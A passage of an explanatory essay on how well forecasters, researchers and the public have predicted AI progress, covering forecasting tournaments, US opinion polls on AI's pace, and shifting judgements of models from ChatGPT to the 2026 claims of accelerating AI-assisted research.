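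A good forecaster should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, because if she could predict that next year's evidence would bring the date forward, she should bring it forward now. In AI Impacts' surveys, the forecast date for when AI could do every task has moved earlier all three times. This hints that researchers have been too slow to update their forecasts, but three moves are very few, and one of them was only a year.

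### Test scores and real-world effects

People seem to underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate its effect on the world.

The most direct check comes from a Metaculus tournament with questions dating from 2019 onwards. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts were not systematically too high or too low. However, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. Their economic forecasts were slightly too high, but the difference could be due to chance.

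This fits the pattern, though Prieto points out some weaknesses. The questions about computing power mostly concerned a ranking of supercomputers that do little AI work, and the number of new papers in any six months depends on when conference deadlines fall. Neither is much of a "real-world effect". Nearly all the forecasts also came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

A survey about 2025 suggests the opposite. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people's forecasts of where various measures would stand at the end of the year. Most of the forecasters were fairly new to AI, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

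| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (1 = expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
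| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were close twice, too low twice and too high once. The worst underestimate was of revenue, a real-world measure. Even Cotra, who finished third, expected only about $17 billion.

The organisers caused part of that error by giving forecasters an outdated revenue total of $4.7 billion. It used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, and by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the supplied total. Applying the same multiple to the correct total gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains about 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, as revenue rose 4.8-fold in a year.

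Up to 2023, forecasts were generally too low for test results and too high for effects, but this pattern doesn't hold after that. It also doesn't hold for Simon's forecast of a chess computer or for the altered images in Steinhardt's contest, where progress fell short of the forecasts.

Whether forecasts are too low or too high may depend on how many things have to go right. A benchmark record needs only one success. If ten companies each have an independent 10% chance of a breakthrough on some test this year, there is a 65% chance that at least one will manage it, so a forecaster who pictures a typical company will guess much too low. Replacing radiologists needs many successes, by software, hospitals, regulators and insurers. If ten independent steps each have a 90% chance of going right, there is only a 35% chance that they all do, so a forecaster who finds each step likely will guess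 too high.

Minerva and GPT-5.2 were single successes of this kind, while Simon's "any work" forecast was an extreme case of needing everything at once. Revenue also fits this explanation, since a company can multiply its sales by finding some eager customers while most of the economy doesn't change. But the explanation was made after the fact, and the SWE-bench Verified forecast doesn't fit it. *AI 2027* doesn't fit either, because it overestimated progress on many of the measures where the expert panel guessed low. The direction of the error on those measures seems to have depended on the forecaster, and *AI 2027* expected AI to speed up its own development.

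### Amara's law

People often explain such mixed results with Amara's law, the saying that we overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Writers usually credit it to Roy Amara, an engineer who ran the Institute for the Future, a Californian research organisation, in the 1970s and 1980s, but the idea is older. In *Libraries of the Future*, published in 1965, the same year as Simon's prediction, the computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider repeated a "modern maxim" that people overestimate what can happen in one year and underestimate what can happen in five or ten. Bill Gates later popularised a version that compares two years with ten.

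The scored forecasts only partly support Amara's law. Hinton's five-year timeline was too short, as the law implies. But Simon overestimated change over twenty years, and the benchmark forecasts were too low over one to three years, both the opposite of what the law implies. The law is about a technology's effects, which may exclude test scores, but forecasters also underestimated revenue, which is an effect, over a single year.

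The saying is also hard to refute because it doesn't specify how long the short run lasts, so whenever a technology disappoints, a defender can claim that the short run isn't over yet.

Exponential growth bias can produce Amara's pattern only when people also exaggerate the current rate of growth. Suppose the effect of a technology is 1 now and doubles every year. Someone who projects the true current rate forward in a straight line will underestimate the effect at every later date. Someone who instead expects the effect to grow by 10 a year will predict 51 in year five, when it is really 32, and 61 in year six, when it is 64. After that, the prediction falls further behind each year. Amara's law therefore describes people who overestimate the current rate and expect growth to be linear, and most of the forecasters in these contests did neither.

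### Exponential growth bias or caution?

Steinhardt's forecasters did not expect the roughly equal yearly gains that growth bias would produce. They predicted MATH scores of about 13%, 21%, 31% and 52% for the four years from 2022, or growth of about two-thirds a year from the starting point of 6.9%. The people who forecast revenue expected it to more than triple. Both groups multiplied the starting figure, but by too small a factor. This resembles Wagenaar's rule, but his students could see the true factor in the numbers they were given, whereas these forecasters had to guess it.

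The expert panel's forecast of 3.4 hours for METR's 80% horizon at the end of 2026 could reflect either linear thinking or trust in METR's long-run trend. The horizon was an hour and a half in April 2026. At METR's slow long-run rate, a doubling every 196 days, it would reach about 3.7 hours by the end of the year. A straight line through the April figure and Claude Opus 4.5's 27 minutes in November 2025 gives about 3.3 hours, though METR measured that model on an older set of tasks. At the faster rate that METR has measured since 2023, the horizon would reach nearly 6 hours. An expert whose forecast was too low may have trusted the longer record over the recent one, which is reasonable with noisy data.

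Growth bias should also get worse over longer periods. Prieto found that the Metaculus forecasts were about as accurate two years ahead as they were less than a year ahead, though that is a narrow range for seeing the effect.

Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at a mathematics olympiad. General caution about technology can't fully explain this low estimate, because they also expected 32 times as much carbon capture as there turned out to be. They may have trusted published plans for carbon capture plants and had no such plans for mathematics.

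A narrower kind of caution, the habit of expecting little change, fits the results better. Good forecasters learn this habit, and it usually makes them right. Across all 38 resolved questions in the 2022 tournament, individual participants did not beat a simple rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. On AI, however, the habit made their forecasts worse, and the superforecasters, who presumably had more of it, did worse than the experts on all four outcomes.

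But a cautious forecaster should also admit how little they know. After two years of scoring forecasts, Steinhardt advised using wider ranges, since most novices make theirs too narrow. In 2022 hardly anyone knew how fast mathematical reasoning would improve, and a forecaster who accounted for that uncertainty would have put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 well above 2.3%.

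## What opinion surveys say about the speed of AI

Unlike forecasters, most people never record numerical predictions, so the main evidence of what they expected from AI comes from opinion polls. In 2026, about half of Americans told pollsters that AI was developing faster than they had expected, and roughly two-thirds said it was developing too fast. Someone who correctly predicted every advance can still think AI is developing too fast, but some news reports treat the two findings as the same.

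### Faster than expected

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a phone survey of 1,397 American adults, conducted between 19 and 23 March 2026. In the survey, 51% said AI was developing faster than people had expected, 38% said about as fast and 8% said not as fast, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points.

| Generation | Say they know a good amount or a great deal about AI | Faster than expected | Don't know or no answer |
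|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z (born 1997–2008) | 64% | 54% | 1% |
| Millennials (1981–1996) | 52% | 49% | 2% |
| Gen X (1965–1980) | 47% | 50% | 4% |
| Baby boomers (1946–1964) | 29% | 54% | 5% |
| Silent generation (1928–1945) | 11% | 42% | 14% |

Only the oldest group stands out, mostly because more of its members gave no answer. Among those who answered, between 49% and 56% of each generation said "faster".

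The generations report very different levels of knowledge about AI but are about equally surprised. If people were surprised mainly because they hadn't been paying attention, Gen Z should have been less surprised than baby boomers. However, people who follow AI closely also see more progress that could surprise them, which may cancel this out. Education made little difference either: 53% of people with a four-year college degree were surprised, compared with 50% of those without one.

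The gap between women (56%) and men (45%) was larger. Women were also more worried about AI (44% were "very concerned", compared with 32% of men), so some people may have used the question about pace to express worry. Worry can't be the whole explanation, though, because independents were much more worried than Republicans but about equally likely to say "faster".

Two months later, the same 51% figure appeared in reports of a different poll. *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly* (Çelebi, 2026) attributed it to a YouGov survey for The Economist, and TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is* presented it alongside YouGov's figures. In the poll of 9–11 May, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked four questions in a row about AI, covering its pace, who would benefit, jobs and its long-term effects, but none was about expectations.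 The figure matches Quinnipiac's and probably came from that poll, in which case these reports do not independently confirm its result.

### Expectations that nobody recorded

The 51% of Americans who reported feeling surprised by AI may not have underestimated it. To find out whether they had, a pollster would have needed to ask them earlier what they expected, then compare their answers with what happened.

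Memory is a poor substitute because people who know how something turned out tend to believe they expected it, which is called hindsight bias. This would make the 51% too low. If 68% of Americans had really expected slower progress, but a quarter of them now wrongly remembered expecting what happened, only 51% would say "faster".

Other mistakes could make the figure too high. In the same poll, 19% of people said they knew hardly anything about AI, and many of them may never have had an expectation about how fast it would progress. If half of that group said "faster" only because AI is constantly in the news, they would account for nearly ten of the 51 points.

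The question also doesn't specify a starting date or a measure of progress. One person might compare today's AI with what she imagined in 2015, and another with last year's chatbot. An engineer who expected time horizons to double every seven months and saw them double every four would answer "faster". So would a retiree who had expected nothing and recently saw a convincing fake video.

Researchers can avoid relying on people's memories of what they expected by recording expectations in advance. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues did this for their own survey in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025). Before seeing the results of the 2021 wave, they and a group of forecasters predicted how Americans would answer. The median forecaster expected 24.4% to support a ban on developing sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences. The actual figure was 57.7%,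 about 33 points higher.

Asking Quinnipiac's question every year would also help, because a single result fits two explanations for people's surprise. If the cause is exponential growth bias, people should be surprised again each year for as long as the growth continues. If they just hadn't heard of ChatGPT, the surprise should wear off.

### Too fast

Several pollsters have asked whether AI is developing too fast. The last column of the table leaves out people who said they weren't sure.

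| Poll | When | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure | Too fast, of those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS | May–July 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% | 60% |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| The Economist/YouGov | 9–11 May 2026 | 71% | 27% | 2% | none | 71% |
| The Economist/YouGov | 29 May–1 June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
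| AP-NORC | Published 8 October 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | none reported | 65% |

Anthis and colleagues asked 1,099 American adults this question in their AIMS survey. The February figures come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), whose sample of 5,119 adults was the largest of the five. The percentages from AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

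The share saying "too fast" fell from 71% to 65% between the two YouGov polls, which were about three weeks apart. Each poll had a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the margin for the difference between them was about 5 points. The 6-point fall was slightly more than chance would explain, and might suggest that Americans had become more relaxed about AI.

Between the two polls, the share saying "too fast" fell by 6 points, "right pace" by 5 and "too slowly" by 1. These falls add up to 12 points, the same as the share who answered "don't know" in the second poll. The first poll's answers had no such option and added up to 100%, so the shares could have fallen without anyone changing their mind. Among people with an opinion, the share saying "too fast" was slightly higher in the second poll.

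The questions were also worded differently. In early May, YouGov asked, "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" Three weeks later, The Economist and YouGov asked, "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?", right after asking whether AI reasons better than humans. In its article on the second poll, YouGov called the earlier question "similar" and gave both results without mentioning the missing option.

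Unsure respondents can also hide a difference between polls. Pew's 63% and AP-NORC's 64%, measured seven months apart, are nearly equal, but Pew let people say they weren't sure. Among those with an opinion, the figures are 75% and 65%. This is weak evidence of a fall, because the pollsters and questions differed, and AP-NORC found an unusually large share who thought AI was moving too slowly.

The increase since 2023 is more likely to be real, because the figures from all four 2026 polls are higher than the AIMS figure in the last column. But its size is very uncertain. The AIMS survey offered "It's fine" as the middle answer, which may attract more people than "about the right pace".

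### What people mean by "too fast"

Some people who say AI is moving too fast are unimpressed by its current abilities. In YouGov's second poll, 43% said AI currently thinks and reasons worse than humans, while 65% said it was advancing too quickly. At least 8% must have given both answers, and probably far more did.

Many people seem to be thinking about AI's consequences. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night, and that his biggest concern was jobs, including his own. Eight in ten Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought the government should prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

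How fast people want AI to develop also depends on the alternative they have in mind. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a September survey of 2,051 adults, most of whom wanted AI development to slow down. Most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China. These views are compatible if China slows down too, but asking about only one of them would give a misleading picture of what people want.

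The share of people who support slowing AI down can exceed the share who say it is moving too fast. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 49% said "too fast", but 71% agreed with the statement "I support public campaigns to slow down AI development". If both percentages cover the same people, at least 22% supported slowing AI down without having said it was too fast. Some were probably unsure about the pace and wanted to be careful. Others may have agreed because people tend to agree with survey statements.

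Polls differ on which groups are most worried about the pace of AI. In early May, YouGov found that 64% of adults under 30 thought AI was moving too fast, compared with 79% of people aged 65 and over. In the AP-NORC poll, the under-30s were more concerned. About two-thirds of Republicans said "too fast" in both YouGov polls, but only about half did in AP-NORC's. Among Democrats, the share was between 71% and 77% in all three polls.

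Real changes in opinion over the summer could explain both differences. Young adults have become more negative about AI on other questions, and President Trump has publicly opposed slowing it down, which may have influenced Republicans. But the pollsters used different samples and questions, and neither repeated its own question months later, so the differences may not reflect any change in opinion.

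### When people expect human-level AI

In 2023, people gave very early dates for AI's future achievements, which would be surprising if the public always underestimated AI. The median AIMS respondent expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. These medians exclude people who answered "never", which makes them slightly earlier.

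Americans surveyed in the summer of 2023 expected AGI in two years. Researchers surveyed that October gave AI an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The public's forecast date passed in the summer of 2025, more than a year before OpenAI announced its "AGI era", and most researchers still don't think AGI exists. This suggests that Americans overestimated the pace of progress.

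Respondents may not have understood what they were predicting. The survey defined "robots/AIs" and "large language models" but not "AGI". Experts often use "AGI" and "human-level AI" to mean roughly the same thing, yet respondents put them three years apart, and they expected superintelligence no later than human-level AI. Their answers look more like reactions to unfamiliar words than considered timelines.

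If the 2023 answers were real expectations, about half of Americans expected AGI by mid-2025. But in March 2026, only 8% told Quinnipiac that AI was moving more slowly than they had expected. Some of the others may think AGI has arrived, since 38% told YouGov that AI could already think and reason as well as humans or better. Hindsight bias may explain some of the rest. The simplest explanation is that many people in 2023 were guessing and soon forgot their answers.

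Anthis and colleagues also asked about sentient AI, and the median respondent in 2023 expected it within five years. Respondents in 2023 expected it sooner than those in 2021 had, but this was the only question whose wording changed between the two waves, so the researchers advise caution in interpreting the shift.

### Practitioners and people outside the United States

All of the polls above are American, so they can't show whether people elsewhere are equally surprised or worried. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed a mostly European group of 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners who research or develop AI in 2025. It asked about AI's effects and abilities rather than its speed. Eighty-three percent of the public thought AI's current effect on society was negative, compared with 46% of practitioners.

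Loakman and Lin came closest to comparing views of capability when they asked about creativity. They found that 74% of the public strongly rejected the idea that AI models can be creative, compared with 32% of practitioners. Practitioners may have a higher opinion of what models can do. But Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may also use the word differently, and count a new combination of existing ideas as creative.

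These percentages don't describe Europeans in general. Loakman and Lin recruited participants through university email lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, and 30% of the public participants, the largest group, worked in technology.

For speed itself, a better comparison is the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, where members of the public and experts nearly agreed when they forecast METR's time horizon, a defined quantity, a few months ahead. The gap of two decades between the public's dates for AGI and researchers' dates for machines that can do every task may therefore have more to do with vague terms than with different beliefs about the current pace. (People who join a forecasting panel may also be better informed than the average member of the public.)

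### Questions asked more than once

Pollsters can measure a change in opinion properly by asking similar samples the same question at different times. None of the questions about pace covered here has been repeated this way, but several related ones have.

Anthis and colleagues asked Americans to rate, from 0 to 100, the extent to which AI can think analytically. The average answer rose only about four points, from 62.7 in late 2021 to 67.1 in spring 2023, although ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the two surveys. One reason may be that people already thought of AI as good at reasoning before most of them had used a language model, as the high starting score suggests, perhaps because of films or chess computers. In a separate 2023 survey, respondents gave large language models 57.7, less than they gave AI in general.

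Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) compares answers from 2023 and 2026 about how well AI does particular tasks. The share of Americans who thought AI was worse than people fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of this shift was toward the view that AI was about as good as people. Helping students with their homework was the only task for which the share who thought AI was better increased, from 26% to 29%.

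These changes are in the same direction as the changes in benchmark scores, but much smaller than someone following the benchmarks might expect. That doesn't show the public is wrong, because Gallup asked about whole tasks, some with serious risks, and people may reasonably want more than a high test score before they rate a machine as highly as a doctor.

People's sense of how much AI affects them has barely changed either. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked the same questions in April 2025 and March 2026, before and after the winter when many programmers changed their minds about coding agents. The share of Americans who had used AI for research rose from 37% to 51%. But in both years 21% said AI affected their daily lives a lot, and the share who said it didn't affect them at all went from 14% to 17%, a change that could be due to chance.

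Figures on chatbot use need the same care as the YouGov pair. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that use rose from a third of adults in 2024 to about half now. However, Pew asked the earlier question only of people who had heard at least a little about chatbots, and worded it differently.

Opinions about whether AI is good or bad have changed much more than opinions about what it can do. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% in eleven months, and the share who expected it to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%.

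Gallup's longer series shows that such opinions can also reverse. The share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 47% by 2026. Measured capability rose throughout, so better models alone can't explain why public opinion of AI first improved and then worsened.

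## How judgements of progress changed within months, 2022 to 2026

Gallup's respondents took years to become more positive about AI and then more negative again, but people who write about AI have reversed their judgements within weeks. In November 2024 news outlets reported that progress was slowing. The next month OpenAI announced o3, which broke records on some of the hardest tests. In August 2025 GPT-5 disappointed many users, and six months later an essay about how dramatically AI had improved got tens of millions of views.

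While these judgements shifted, the best released models kept gaining about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Most of the reversals had more to do with which models people compared, which ones they could see and what companies had led them to expect than with changes in the pace of progress. In late 2026 the pace may have changed too.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, so the public saw two generations of model in three and a half months. But GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, dates from March 2022, a year before GPT-4. Anyone who judged the pace of progress by the two launch dates would have overestimated it more than threefold.

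About a week after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training more powerful models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed. He later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little about safety from the extra time. By September 2026 he wanted the industry to slow down. This is consistent with his earlier position, because he thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models that they couldn't learn from the old ones.

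The first widespread alarm about the pace of progress came when the ECI was rising at about half its later rate, though the early scores are uncertain. At the time, the number of people who had tried a language model was growing much faster than the models were improving.

### Reports of a wall, then o3 and DeepSeek R1

In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that simply making models bigger no longer brought proportional gains. The Information and Bloomberg had just reported similar slowdowns at Google and Anthropic, and many articles said that AI had hit a wall, as Lovely recounts. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, which did well on François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles. Chollet, whom some people consider a sceptic about scaling, called it a "genuine breakthrough".

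The reports now look badly timed, because Epoch AI has since found that both its index and METR's time horizons had started rising faster before the reports appeared. But neither measure existed yet that November.

Sutskever may also have been right about the method he was discussing, which was training ever larger models on ever more text. Since September 2024, the best models without reasoning have improved less than half as fast on the ECI as reasoning models. Progress from the older method seems to have slowed a little, if anything, while a newer method took over. It was a mistake to conclude from one method's smaller gains that AI as a whole was slowing down.

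Better evidence about the overall pace came out in the same month, but it was harder to sum up in a headline. METR gave human experts and AI agents the same unfamiliar problems in machine learning research. The agents did better than the experts when both had two hours. The typical expert did better when both had eight hours, though the best agents still beat well over a third of the experts.

Opinion moved again in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. DeepSeek reported scores close to those of OpenAI's o1. A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in one day.

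R1 did little to advance the state of the art, since OpenAI had already reported higher scores for o3. It made news because it was cheap and came from a company that few Americans had heard of. Investors' worry that developers would need fewer chips than expected was also about cost. Yet within three months, someone who read only the headlines would have seen both that AI had stopped improving and that it was improving too fast for American companies to keep their lead.

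### GPT-5 and the choice of comparison

How large an advance GPT-5 was depends almost entirely on which earlier model it is compared with. GPT-5 scores 150 on the ECI. The table shows how far that is above the scores of four earlier OpenAI models, and the yearly rate of progress each gap implies.

| Compared with | Released | GPT-5's lead in ECI points | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 2 | 12 |
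| o3 | April 2025 | 3 | 9 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 24 | 10 |

GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 is twelve times its lead over o3-pro, but the yearly rates are all fairly similar, and the scores are too imprecise for the differences between those rates to mean much. At 14 points a year, two months of progress comes to 2.3 points, so GPT-5's lead over o3-pro was about what the trend implied. METR's time horizons show the same pattern. GPT-5's horizon was 61 times as long as GPT-4's and only 1.8 times as long as o3's.

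People who called GPT-5 a small step and those who called it a huge one could therefore both be right. It was a mistake to conclude from the small step that progress had slowed without considering how little time had passed.

The name made this error more likely. GPT-4 had been a big improvement on GPT-3, and a model called GPT-5 seemed to promise another improvement of that kind. OpenAI did deliver one, but it had already released most of it under other names, and heavy users had got used to it. If OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the same model would have arrived as a 24-point jump. (Many ordinary users had never tried o3, but they were comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4o, often on its manner.)

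OpenAI's marketing made things worse by raising expectations before the release. Altman said that GPT-3 was like talking to a high-school student, GPT-4 like talking to a college student, and GPT-5 like talking to an expert with a PhD. Someone who expects a PhD-level expert will notice any mistake that a high-school student wouldn't make, and language models still made many of those.

### Many small releases

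More frequent releases can make steady progress look like a slowdown. OpenAI took 34 months to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but announced o3 about three months after it introduced o1. If models gain 14 points a year, a model released 34 months after the last one improves on it by about 40 points, and one released after three months improves by 3.5. Even if the pace of progress doubled, the three-month gain would be 7 points, which would still look small next to GPT-4's.

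The journalist Shakeel Hashim reviewed a year of such releases in Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025). At Christmas 2024 the best model available was o1, with a METR time horizon of 41 minutes. A year later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 2 hours 53 minutes, about four times as long. Much of the public debate that year was about whether AI was slowing down.

If this fourfold increase had come in six equal steps, each new model would have had a horizon about 27% longer than the last. METR's interval for GPT-5 runs from just under 2 hours to 8 hours, so METR could not have reliably detected a step of that size, and people using chatbots for simple tasks would have been even less able to.

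Hashim also argues that the year's total progress went unnoticed because most of the gains were in coding agents, which few journalists or policymakers use. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI was finding that model improvements no longer mattered much to the average ChatGPT user, whose questions the existing models already answered well enough. Users like this were right that progress had stalled for their own purposes.

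### "Something Big Is Happening"

On 10 February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes an AI writing assistant, posted an essay on the social network X called "Something Big Is Happening". Two days later it had 73 million views by X's "not-always-reliable metrics", according to QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026). (A view on X doesn't mean that anybody read to the end.)

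Shumer compared the moment to February 2020, when most people didn't yet realise what Covid-19 would do. He wrote that he was no longer needed for the technical work of his job. He described asking for an app, leaving for four hours and coming back to finished work that was usually perfect.

Shumer (2026) describes the pace in two conflicting ways in *Something big is happening in AI*, the abridged version that Fortune published. He compares it to noticing that the water has been rising around you "and is now at your chest", which suggests steady progress crossing a threshold. He also says the new models aren't incremental improvements but "a different thing entirely", which implies a jump. The ECI supports the first description. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models he recommends, scored 155.0, if anything slightly below the trend. But METR's estimate of the model's time horizon is too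 imprecise to rule out a jump on long programming tasks.

Shumer also predicted that if AI "kind of works" for a task today, it will almost certainly do it near perfectly in six months. We can check this against METR's success curve. Suppose that horizons double every three to four months and that the 80% horizon is between a fifth and a tenth of the 50% horizon. If a model completes a task half the time today, the success rate would be between 65% and 77% in six months, and reaching 95% would take between 15 and 28 months. If "kind of works" means 80%, the rate after six months would be 88% to 93%, which is closer to his prediction.

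The Covid comparison has a similar problem. Shumer recalls that the world changed in about three weeks. If infections double every three days, three weeks allows seven doublings, but seven doublings of the time horizon take about two years. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, objects instead that markets, regulation and liability slow the spread of a technology but not of a virus. He also complains that Shumer's evidence is almost entirely personal. That is a serious weakness, given how badly METR's programmers misjudged their own speed.

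Other critics accepted that AI had improved. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing*, agreed that AI can do long, complex tasks at record speed, but called the tone and other conclusions of Shumer's essay irresponsible. *"Something Big Is Happening" Is Worth Reading, Not Swallowing Whole* likewise accepted some of Shumer's facts but questioned the conclusions he drew from them. These critics were arguing about what would happen to people's jobs, whereas the argument in November 2024 had been about whether AI was still getting much better.

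### Claims of acceleration in 2026

In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI had gone in four years from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. That comparison doesn't show whether progress sped up, slowed down or held steady over those years. In September he wrote that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

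The same month, Naam, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, argued that AI's help was real but far too weak to cause a runaway. By his estimate, the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In the simplest version of such a loop, each point of progress lets AI contribute *r* further points, each of those contributes *r* more, and the total is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*)

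The sum grows without limit once *r* reaches 1. If *r* is now 0.1 to 0.2, AI adds only 11% to 25% to progress. Naam's own model is more detailed. He also saw no sign yet that progress had sped up, according to the summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, though he expected it to remain extremely fast. He admitted that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

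Naam relied on public data, while Amodei could see three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October, according to dates in The Indian Express. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled also relies on unreleased models. The finding supports Amodei's claim that progress had accelerated, but not necessarily his date for the acceleration, since METR measured from October 2025.

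The published estimates of the speedup also rose quickly. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the company's tests of the model, put it at 1.5 times or more, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times, and METR's November report put it at 1.9. METR's figure was higher than the Haiku card's because it included newer models, as Infobae explains. But METR's 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the three figures are compatible with a pace that didn't change that autumn.

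Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, responded that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that reactions to Amodei's September essay ranged from calling it a marketing ploy before the sale to saying its proposal didn't go nearly far enough.

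Forecasters changed their dates within weeks of METR's report. Eli Lifland's median for an AI that could take over AI research went from about 2030 to 2027. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo had put the chance of an acceleration like the one METR described at only about 4%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks the changes should have come months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same thing.

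A modest change in the rate can reasonably lead to a large change in the date. Suppose a forecaster expects such an AI once the best models have gained another 40 ECI points. At 14 points a year, that takes almost three years. At 1.9 times that rate, it takes 18 months. METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, which gives a range of 26 months down to 11. Her date could therefore move more than a year earlier or later each time METR revised its estimate, even if her reasoning was always sound.

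### Moving standards and the AI effect

People also judge progress by standards that change as machines improve. Around 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler remarked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Pamela McCorduck's 1979 history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, described critics who dismissed each new success, such as a program that played good checkers, as not really thinking. This habit became known as the AI effect. People who judge this way will always find that AI has made little progress towards intelligence, because they stop counting each achievement once a machine manages it.

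Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, two psychologists then at Stanford, tested a related idea after noticing that people discussing the victories of AlphaGo, a program that beat the best players of the board game Go, tended to turn to what AI still couldn't do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes their experiments. The two psychologists listed ten attributes that people share with AI, such as using logic and language, and ten that seem distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour and feeling love. They surveyed 200 people, and most saw the difference in the same way.

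About 800 other people then read an article about either an AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each of the twenty attributes is to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctively human attributes. In another experiment, telling people that AI was improving had the same effect.

Santoro and Monin had also expected people to rate the attributes that AI shares as less essential, but participants who read about AI considered logic and language just as essential as the others did. The experiments therefore support only half of the traditional AI effect, since people gave more weight to what machines lack but no less to what machines can do. Participants were also judging what is essential to being human, and someone can decide that love matters more than she thought without underrating a chatbot. Santoro and Monin note that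 they ran the experiments before ChatGPT made language models familiar, so people may respond differently now.

Changing a standard can be right. Chess once seemed to require general intelligence, because the people who played it well had it. In 1997 a computer that could do nothing else beat the world champion, and it was sensible to conclude that chess had been a poor test. A critic who asks whether maintainers would accept code that passed SWE-bench Verified is likewise correcting a test that was too easy.

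A critic who sets the standard before seeing the result is easier to trust. Chollet published his puzzles years before o3 and gave it credit when it did well on them. A critic who only explains afterwards why a success doesn't count can't be proved wrong. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, points out that in 2023 people complained that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and says an AI has now solved one of mathematics' most famous open problems in 88 hours. Anyone who thought the addition errors mattered but dismisses the proof should be able to explain why.

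Standards can also become looser. AGI has no agreed definition, which helped OpenAI when it announced an "AGI era" and also helps critics who want to deny that anything has changed.

### Opinion tracked month by month

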